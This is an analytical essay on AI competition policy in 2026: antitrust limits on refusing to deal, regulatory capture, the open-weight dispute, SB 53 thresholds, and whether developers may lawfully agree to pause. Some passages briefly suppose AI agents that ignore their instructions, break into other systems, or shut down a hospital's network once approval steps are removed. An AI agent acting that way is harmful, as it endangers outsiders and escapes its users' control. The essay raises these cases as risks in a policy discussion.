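American law generally lets a company choose its customers. The main exception for a company acting alone applies to monopolists. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains. The company had stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the fourth mountain's owner and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival, even at full retail price. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court placed that case at or near the outer limit of what the law forbids.

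Windsurf's complaint resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that Anthropic ended an existing business relationship with a customer that was willing to pay. But the defendant in that case owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains, while Anthropic competed with Google and OpenAI, and Windsurf was promoting Gemini almost immediately. Anthropic could also cite its shortage of computing power. OpenClaw's users would have an even weaker case, because they could still buy Claude at the price other API customers paid.

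In *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986), Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop offered the broader theory that a firm can harm competition by raising its rivals' costs, even if it drives none of them out of business. They asked whether a firm's conduct significantly raised those costs and, if so, whether this gave the firm power to raise its own prices.

Suppose a startup pays Anthropic $20 a month per customer for Claude and sells its agent for $30, while Anthropic sells its own agent for $40. If Anthropic raises the startup's price for Claude to $45, the startup has to charge more than $45 to make a profit, and Anthropic can raise the price of its own agent too. But if OpenAI offers an equally good model for $22, the startup switches, its cost per customer rises by only $2, and Anthropic gains very little.

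Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could close off that alternative by agreeing to cut off the startup together. But the law restricts boycotts agreed between competitors much more than one company's refusal to sell. Incumbents therefore have more legal freedom to cut off a customer individually, even though the customer can get around that kind of cutoff more easily.

### When users simply switch

A cutoff hurts most when the supplier's model is clearly the best for the job and the customer is a company the supplier can identify. Windsurf met both conditions in 2025, and programmers particularly wanted Claude.

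OpenClaw was much harder to cut off, because its users can choose another model in the settings. According to its documentation, it supports subscription-style plans from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen, MiniMax and Z.ai. All three Chinese suppliers are on the American agencies' list, so someone who leaves Claude over its price might end up paying for a model that learned partly from Claude. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that some users also considered running models on their own machines after the April cutoff. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so they are good enough for many everyday tasks.

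An incumbent can make both switching and distillation harder by offering a model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Companies without access can't train their own models on its answers. But the developer gives up the revenue from a general release, and the ability stays scarce only until a competitor sells something similar.

A supplier that wanted more cautious agents could also offer cheap access only to products that met its safety conditions. Anthropic, for example, could have let OpenClaw stay on its subscriptions if the maintainers turned approvals on by default. Unlike a higher price, that would have affected autonomy directly. But OpenClaw's maintainers would have had little reason to accept, because OpenAI offered its own subscriptions without that condition.

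## Incumbents ask governments to bind their rivals

If an incumbent stops selling to a bold startup, a competitor can still supply it. A law can prevent this by binding every supplier at once, and it can also bind the startup itself.

### Why an incumbent may want a rule

Suppose an approval step costs a developer $100 million a year in lost sales if rival agents don't have one, but only $10 million if they all do, because customers who dislike the step can't switch to an agent without it. If the step saves the developer $40 million in lawsuits and lost reputation, the developer will leave it out when acting alone but support a law that requires it of everyone. Anthropic's offer to wait longer before using new models if its competitors do too follows similar reasoning.

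The law might also help the developer by keeping competitors out. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million spends half. The startup may close even if its agent is safe. An incumbent can want the law for either reason or both, and would probably make the same public arguments in each case.

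### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. This idea is now called regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new firms. Such control is often worth more to an industry than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it.

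One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. The limits were looser in states where railroads carried freight further on average, and so faced less competition from trucks. For four-wheel trucks, each extra 100 miles in the average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. But the limits were also looser where roads were better, which suggests that states were partly trying to prevent damage to weak roads.

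ProMarket published a criticism that Stigler's phrase "as a rule" claims too much. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that a regulation can improve safety overall and still favour large firms. For example, large drug companies can much more easily afford to prove that a new drug works than small ones can.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how moral and commercial motives can support the same law. Baptists wanted bars and liquor stores to close on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted this too because it shut their legal competitors for a day. Yandle, then executive director of the FTC, had noticed while reviewing proposed regulations that companies sometimes feared he would remove costly rules.

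The theory explains why a law gets support, but it doesn't show whether the law is good. The Baptists could have been right about alcohol regardless of who profited. The theory is also harder to apply when one company has both motives, as an AI developer does if it sincerely fears dangerous agents and would earn more with fewer competitors.

### The dispute of July 2026

On July 16, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration were again interested in restricting Chinese models. In 2025, officials had considered:

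- adding Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using supply-chain rules against Chinese open-weight models
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using them.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation had blocked all four, but some of them had since left.

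These plans targeted Chinese models rather than open weights in general. The distinction made little difference to American companies that relied on cheap open-weight models, since most of the best ones were Chinese.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the public opposition, although Willison credits Microsoft with organising the letter that set out its case. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24, argued that open-weight models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. Its signatories conceded that a developer loses control of its weights after release, but they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders could find and fix flaws in open models that closed developers might miss. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and give startups more access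 to computing power.

The letter began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, and had 235 by early August. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic declined to sign.

Many signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open-weight models, and Meta and Mistral have published their own. Techdirt quotes a New York Times report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that restrictions would cement OpenAI's and Anthropic's lead. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites the Times's finding that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI therefore seems to have supported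 open weights in public while seeking limits on the companies that made the strongest open-weight models.

### Anthropic's three proposals

Amodei answered on July 27 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate businesses were unlikely to launch attacks. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his aim. He proposed three other measures.

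Amodei wants to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. He argues that China can't make enough chips to train models more powerful than America's. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government could use such models to gain military superiority and repress people, whether or not it published the weights.

Chip controls hold back a careful Chinese developer as much as a reckless one. They also do nothing about an American startup that removes its approval steps, or about weights that people have already downloaded. They could still support restraint indirectly by lengthening American developers' lead. If that lead were 12 months instead of 6, a six-week delay would use up about an eighth of it instead of about a quarter. But the lead might not last if China learned to make enough powerful chips itself.

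Amodei wants policies to deter Chinese companies from copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation. The letter's signatories defended ordinary distillation but supported targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, so they disagreed with him fairly little on this issue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened offenders with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta warning about dangers*.

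Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks the tests would have to be global to work, and that China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

The tests are the proposal most relevant to autonomy, because they could show that a model breaks into other systems or ignores its instructions. They could also exclude the strongest open-weight models. If testers assume that users will remove a model's safeguards, an open-weight model may fail where an equally capable closed model passes. The open-weight model might really be more dangerous, but failing it would have the same effect on competition as a ban.

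The two sides also disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, particularly in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while vaccines and other defences took years. The signatories' argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for pandemics, because a software company can fix a flaw in days once a model finds it.

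### The protectionism charge and the reply

In July, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". In August he repeated his claim that Amodei was using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

Amodei defended Anthropic in a post on X, writing that the company tries to design rules that slow the leading developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks then attacked the idea of a regulator, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. He expected long queues for approval, which Chinese developers would not face.

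In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) mostly sides with Amodei. Kahn accepts that restaurant chains probably comply with food-safety rules more easily than independents, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is only partly convincing, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model. If only five or six companies can afford to compete, a rule that drives out one of them does much more damage than a rule that closes one restaurant.

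Amodei's reply also leaves out some of the rivals Sacks had in mind. An exemption for small developers protects a startup with a modest model, but not a company like Moonshot, whose models are good enough to take business from Claude.

The simplest version of the capture charge doesn't fit Anthropic well, because a regulator with real power can also act against the company that asked for regulation. In summer 2026, after Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a flaw the White House had identified, export controls forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Anthropic kept asking for compulsory tests afterward. That is some evidence of sincerity, though a company can also accept an occasional loss to get a rule it expects to benefit from overall.

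Neither side got a binding rule that summer. The White House's voluntary August framework invited developers to submit models for government review up to 30 days before release, but it left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that policy on Chinese models was "far from resolved". Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that even a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against people who had already downloaded the weights.

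### Whom the thresholds reach

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies by setting thresholds. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets two. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

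Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and disclose their assessments of catastrophic risk.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million. The higher revenue threshold exempts more competitors, the opposite of what the capture theory would predict.

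The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties. They lose this exemption if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A separate exemption covers free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

| Actor | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's 2026 proposal | EU duties for general-purpose models |
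|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | All duties | Covered | All duties, including those for systemic risk |
| Z.ai, with $105 million in revenue in 2025 | Basic duties at most | Covered only if it spends over $1 billion on research and development | Full duties for any model with systemic risk |
| A university with a small open-weight model | None | Exempt | Reduced duties |
| A startup that builds an agent on Claude | None | Exempt | Usually none |
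| OpenClaw | None | Exempt | None |

The thresholds weaken the charge that incumbents want to crush startups, but they exempt many of the developers that liability deters least. A company with $20 million in assets and a reckless agent falls below every revenue threshold in the table. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need another law.

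Stigler found that small firms have more influence over regulation than their market share would suggest. Under the 1959 US oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. An exemption for small AI developers may therefore reflect their political influence as much as any evidence that they are safe.

Thresholds based on computing power could also miss dangerous distilled models, since distillation is, by Amodei's account, a much cheaper way to build a strong model. His July call to test all sufficiently capable models would cover them, but Anthropic's June proposal might not. However, the June document suggests that a threshold based on capability may become necessary.

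Lawmakers could ease the dilemma by considering what each duty costs when deciding whom it covers. A rule that every commercial agent must ask for approval before transferring money would cost a startup little, so startups would need no exemption. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year could apply only to models with dangerous capabilities, and the government could pay for a small developer's tests. Neither rule would stop a hobbyist from turning off approvals at home.

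### Telling a safety rule from a barrier to entry

A company's motives are hard to establish, so examining the rule it asks for is more useful. A safety rule should treat two equally dangerous models alike, whoever made them. A ban on Chinese models fails this test, while a limit on models that can break into well-defended networks passes it.

It also helps to ask whether a measure less harmful to competition would achieve the stated purpose. Stigler applied this reasoning to the oil import quotas, which the government justified by citing national defence. A tariff could also have limited imports, but the extra money would have gone to the Treasury instead of the oil companies. In AI, if the worry is that a hosted Chinese model might leak a bank's data, security requirements for the host would address it without excluding the model.

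A rule that incumbents support should require something they don't already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that most state AI laws that passed were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that no existing law, and none of the three leading developers' proposals, requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing SB 53. Its support for a compulsory waiting period is better evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices, because the wait would slow its own research.

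It also matters who runs the tests and whether a careful newcomer can pass them in a reasonable time. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body with federal oversight, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Such a body would have access to developers' expertise, but it might design its tests around the procedures that Google and OpenAI already use. Anthropic's proposal includes some protection against favouritism, such as assigning evaluators at random and letting developers challenge decisions in court.

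The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal described preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in much more detail than thresholds or measurement methods. A law written that way could free incumbents from strict state rules before anyone had worked out how to test their models.

Once a rule takes effect, regulators can check its results. If careful startups pass at about the same rate as incumbents and serious accidents become rarer, the rule is probably improving safety. If startups with good safety records leave the market and accidents continue as before, the rule is mainly protecting incumbents.

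## When breaking restraint helps the public and when it harms it

Antitrust authorities protect mavericks because they assume the coordination a maverick disrupts harms the public. This is nearly always true of price cartels, because a maverick's lower prices save buyers money and let more people buy.

Breaking restraint can harm the public when firms are holding back something dangerous. Suppose the large AI developers make their agents ask before connecting to a stranger's computer, and a startup doesn't. The startup's customers save time, but if its agent shuts down a hospital's network, patients who never bought the agent suffer. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Buyers can gain from a maverick while the public as a whole loses. The concern is much smaller when the step a maverick drops protects only its own customers, who can judge the risk for themselves.

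### Weighing the cost against the risk

Suppose restraint costs users $2 billion a year in lost time and missing features, and the feared accident would do $500 billion in harm. These figures are invented. Restraint is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $2 billion in expected harm a year, so it must cut the yearly probability of the accident by more than 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points.

The answer then depends on how likely the accident was to begin with. The table assumes that restraint halves the risk.

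| Yearly chance without restraint | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0.75 billion | −$1.25 billion |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5% | $12.5 billion | $10.5 billion |

Someone who puts the chance at 0.3% should oppose this restraint even if it removed the danger completely, while someone who puts it at 5% should support it even if it removed only a twelfth of the danger. They could therefore disagree about whether a maverick helps the public even if they agree about everything else.

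Experience would settle their disagreement very slowly. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. At 1% a year it is 90%, and at 5% it is 60%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be modest evidence against the 5% estimate and would hardly help distinguish between the other two. Smaller accidents and tests of what agents try to do can provide evidence sooner, but people still have to judge how often a small accident could have become a large one.

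The other two figures are also open to dispute. If the worst accident would do $50 trillion in harm, restraint has to cut its probability by only 0.004 percentage points, a change too small to measure. An argument that relies on such a large harm can justify almost any restraint, so it needs particularly careful checking. Lost convenience, meanwhile, may be a small part of what restraint costs. If restraint also delayed medical advances worth $20 billion a year, the total cost would be $22 billion, and with a harm of $500 billion the threshold would rise to 4.4 percentage points.

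A single maverick rarely undoes all of the restraint. Suppose restraint by every developer cuts the yearly risk of a disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $5 billion. A startup with 5% of users then abandons restraint, and its users gain $0.1 billion. If the risk is proportional to the number of unrestrained agents running, the startup undoes 5% of the protection and adds $0.25 billion in expected harm. But if one capable agent could cause the disaster alone, the startup might undo 80% of the protection and add $4 billion in expected harm.

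In that second case, the remaining developers' users still bear $1.9 billion of the cost, while the protection left is worth only $1 billion. Unless someone can stop the startup, the public would be better off if the other developers abandoned restraint too. An incumbent that follows a maverick may therefore be making a reasonable decision in a situation the maverick has made worse.

### The best case for the maverick

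Restraint can be profitable when all the leading firms practise it together. Imagine five developers that each spend $20 billion a year on training, largely to take customers from one another. If they all halve their spending, each saves $10 billion and none falls behind the others. Users pay the same subscriptions for models that improve more slowly. The developers would want this deal even if AI were perfectly safe, and they could describe it in the same words as a pause sincerely meant for safety.

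Four subscribers made a similar complaint in a lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they allege the companies agreed to slow down and that this would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

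Restraint can also concentrate power. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies, so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, points out that Google could secure its browser before smaller rivals had the same chance, and that the security company CrowdStrike got access while smaller competitors didn't. On this view, a maverick that released a similar model would give everyone else the same tools.

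Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn that with fewer developers, much of the economy may rely on one or a few models, so a single flaw can affect all of it. But they also think concentration may make developers more careful, because competition pushes them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. They don't establish which effect is larger.

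Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. If an AI system would help doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients will die if it arrives a year late. However, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

The fears may be wrong. Singh recalls that OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, as possibly too dangerous, and that the expected large-scale harm didn't follow its release. This example should make people more sceptical of developers' warnings, but a harmless outcome doesn't show that withholding a model was a mistake. If each of 100 withheld models had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, about 99 of them would turn out to be harmless, and withholding them could still have been right. The evidence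 about Mythos Preview was also more concrete, since that model had found thousands of real security flaws.

Together, these arguments are persuasive against restraint that is secret, indefinite or profitable for the firms practising it. They are less persuasive when a maverick's customers get the benefits and outsiders bear the danger. The same patient might gain from faster medical AI and might be harmed by an agent that shuts down their hospital, and a startup's sales figures don't show which matters more to that patient.

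### When carmakers agreed to clean less

Firms can also coordinate to keep safety low. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for running a cartel with Daimler from 2009 to 2014. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

The case concerned diesel cars that inject a liquid called AdBlue into their exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings, the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and how far a car should travel between refills. Each therefore knew the others wouldn't try to win customers with cleaner cars. The Commission found that they had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required and had agreed not to compete by using it.

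This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of customers. It was separate from the Volkswagen emissions-cheating scandal. The agreement could be illegal even if the cars met the legal standard.

Here a maverick would have helped outsiders. If one company had fitted a larger tank and advertised a cleaner car, its rivals might have had to follow, and people who never bought a diesel would have breathed better air. So the danger to third parties counts against a maverick when firms have agreed on a minimum level of safety, but not when they have agreed on a maximum.

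An AI cartel could set a maximum in much the same way. Developers might agree to run only the tests the law requires, or never to advertise that their agents are safer than a rival's. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to raise the standard of testing, or to assure one another that none of them will spend more on it.

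The Commission accepted some of what the engineers had discussed. It told the carmakers that they could standardise the opening for filling the AdBlue tank, discuss AdBlue quality standards and jointly develop dosing software. By analogy, AI developers would probably run less legal risk by agreeing on a common format for reporting accidents than by agreeing on how much testing each of them will do.

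### Why American courts may refuse to weigh the danger

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, comparing the benefits to competition with the harm. But they condemn a few types "per se", without considering the firms' reasons. Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually in that group, and an agreement to stop developing or releasing models looks very much like one.

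Even under the rule of reason, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and the engineers couldn't ask a court to decide otherwise for their industry.

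The ruling makes the welfare comparison above awkward to present in court. Even if a developer proved that a pause costs users $2 billion and prevents $5 billion in expected harm, a judge might answer that the law doesn't permit this kind of comparison. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees some room for a different result. AI's dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any sale, so a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test. No court appears to have decided that question.

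A reasonable argument for the strict rule is that nearly every cartel can find some danger in competition, and judges are poorly placed to tell whether the yearly risk from an AI model is 0.3% or 5%. A legislature can hear from the outsiders who would bear the risk, and voters can remove its members. But the legislature may do nothing, and then the strict rule favours the developer that won't hold back.

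The September lawsuit may test some of this. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, particularly rival leaders' favourable responses to Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Those responses are weak evidence of an agreement, since people can support the same proposal without promising one another anything. Amodei had also written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he didn't think the companies were already free to settle the matter. Anthropic's delay in November seems safe even under the plaintiffs' theory, because the company announced it as a unilateral decision.

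### Joint tests, shared standards and pauses

The legal risk depends heavily on what developers do together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers several kinds of cooperation, including four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and they all resume once they meet agreed safety conditions.

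| Arrangement | Risk under American law | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Low | Courts would probably weigh the benefits |
| Setting standards through a recognised body | Fairly low | A statute guarantees the rule of reason |
| Pausing by individual choice | Low | There is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, who can tell everyone to pause | Uncertain | One firm's failed test stops another firm's work |
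| A direct agreement to pause | High | It may count as a per se illegal limit on output |
| A pause required by law | None | Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public. Tests on unreleased models could catch dangers earlier, though they might also reveal when a competitor plans to launch a product. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain why the two companies didn't test each other's unreleased models. They also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep those models from a competitor.

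The arrangement with the auditor is the most interesting for developers who want a lasting pause. Each company signs a contract only with the auditor, and objective tests leave little room for bargaining over who stops when. But the companies would still know that their commitments depended on one another. Felstead thinks this arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though it could still function as a joint limit on output.

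A pause among developers works better if they make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish cheating. But each of those features also helps a plaintiff prove that they made an agreement. A pause with fewer of them is legally safer but easier for a maverick to break.

European law raises similar problems. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & antitrust*, examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI developers, some possible at the time and others meant for more advanced AI. They concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The article has an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable. Joint research has a clear way to qualify. A pause fits the exception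 less easily, because its benefit is preventing an accident, and many of the people it protects won't be customers.

Hua and Belfield agree with Felstead that cooperation can make AI safer and that the legal conflict is real. They differ mainly in which law they examine, and Felstead looks more closely at how the design of a pause changes the risk. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, is less worried. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes already give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

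### Proposals for a safe harbour

A safe harbour protects firms from antitrust liability if they meet certain conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already gives joint research and standards bodies partial protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and firms that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount.

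The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, as a pause does. Felstead would amend it to cover restrictions that developers can link to a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous ability. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaching antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance about the risks of advanced AI. Its draft would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would make it easier for Google to warn OpenAI about a dangerous flaw, but a court might not treat a joint pause as "assistance".

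The agencies could act without Congress by issuing the guidance on collaboration that they began considering in February. They took comments until April 24. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, urged them to protect joint research, safety testing and technical standards. He would not protect naked agreements on output or rules that exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason. His proposal would help developers test agents together but probably wouldn't protect a direct agreement to delay those agents.

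The inquiry doesn't seem to have produced new guidance yet. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating their old guidelines. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on November 17, when the Chamber published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of a panel it had assembled. Most of the panel opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. One member warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought that the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably prevents the agencies from weighing safety against competition at all, which would limit what the agencies could promise in any guidance.

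In the meantime, developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Singh notes that the department issued these letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic to companies cooperating to supply protective equipment. For Project Glasswing, Singh would use the procedure to check how long the members keep exclusive access and whether they use the model only to fix security flaws. But a letter wouldn't stop state governments or customers from suing, and customers brought the September case.

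US politicians and officials have shown little enthusiasm for going further. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request both stricter regulation and permission to agree on limits. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that one American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations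 before judging them.

These safe harbours would let willing developers coordinate, but none would bind a maverick startup that refused to join. The developers could put more pressure on the startup if the safe harbour also let them jointly refuse to sell it their models. That would make restraint much harder to break, but the developers could also use it against any competitor they disliked. A law that applied to the startup directly would be safer, because the developers wouldn't choose its targets.

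### Telling protective restraint from a cartel

Regulators can look for signs that restraint serves the firms more than the public, even though nobody can observe a developer's motives directly or measure a yearly risk to within 0.4 percentage points.

Regulators can start by asking who gains from a pause. If developers cut their training budgets, keep the savings and do no extra safety work, the pause looks like the profitable deal between five developers described earlier. But if they spend the savings on security and testing, and later incidents become rarer or less serious, outsiders are probably getting some benefit for the users' $2 billion. Regulators should also check that every developer remains free to be more careful than the agreement requires, a test the AdBlue cartel would have failed.

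Protective restraint should usually be public, because a developer that wants to reassure people has good reason to tell them about it. Some details, such as how to exploit an unfixed flaw, have to stay private, but the existence of the agreement and its main terms don't. The restraint should also have an end date or an ending condition that outsiders can check. Anthropic's November delay was public and had a date, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company is satisfied enough to end it. That is a small concern for one firm acting alone, but it would be a larger one if all its competitors had agreed to wait with it.

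Prices are the traditional sign of a cartel, but they are harder to interpret in AI, where the price of a given ability usually falls. Suppose the price of a certain task has been halving every year and is now $10. If developers agree to pause and the price is still $10 a year later, customers are paying twice what they would have expected. Some of the difference could have an innocent cause, since a pause delays the new models that help lower prices, and a chip shortage could also keep prices up. A better comparison is with products outside the agreement. If developers agreed only to keep approval steps for payments, the agreement shouldn't affect the price of their image generators. If that price rises at all five companies with no increase in costs, regulators should ask what else the companies discussed.
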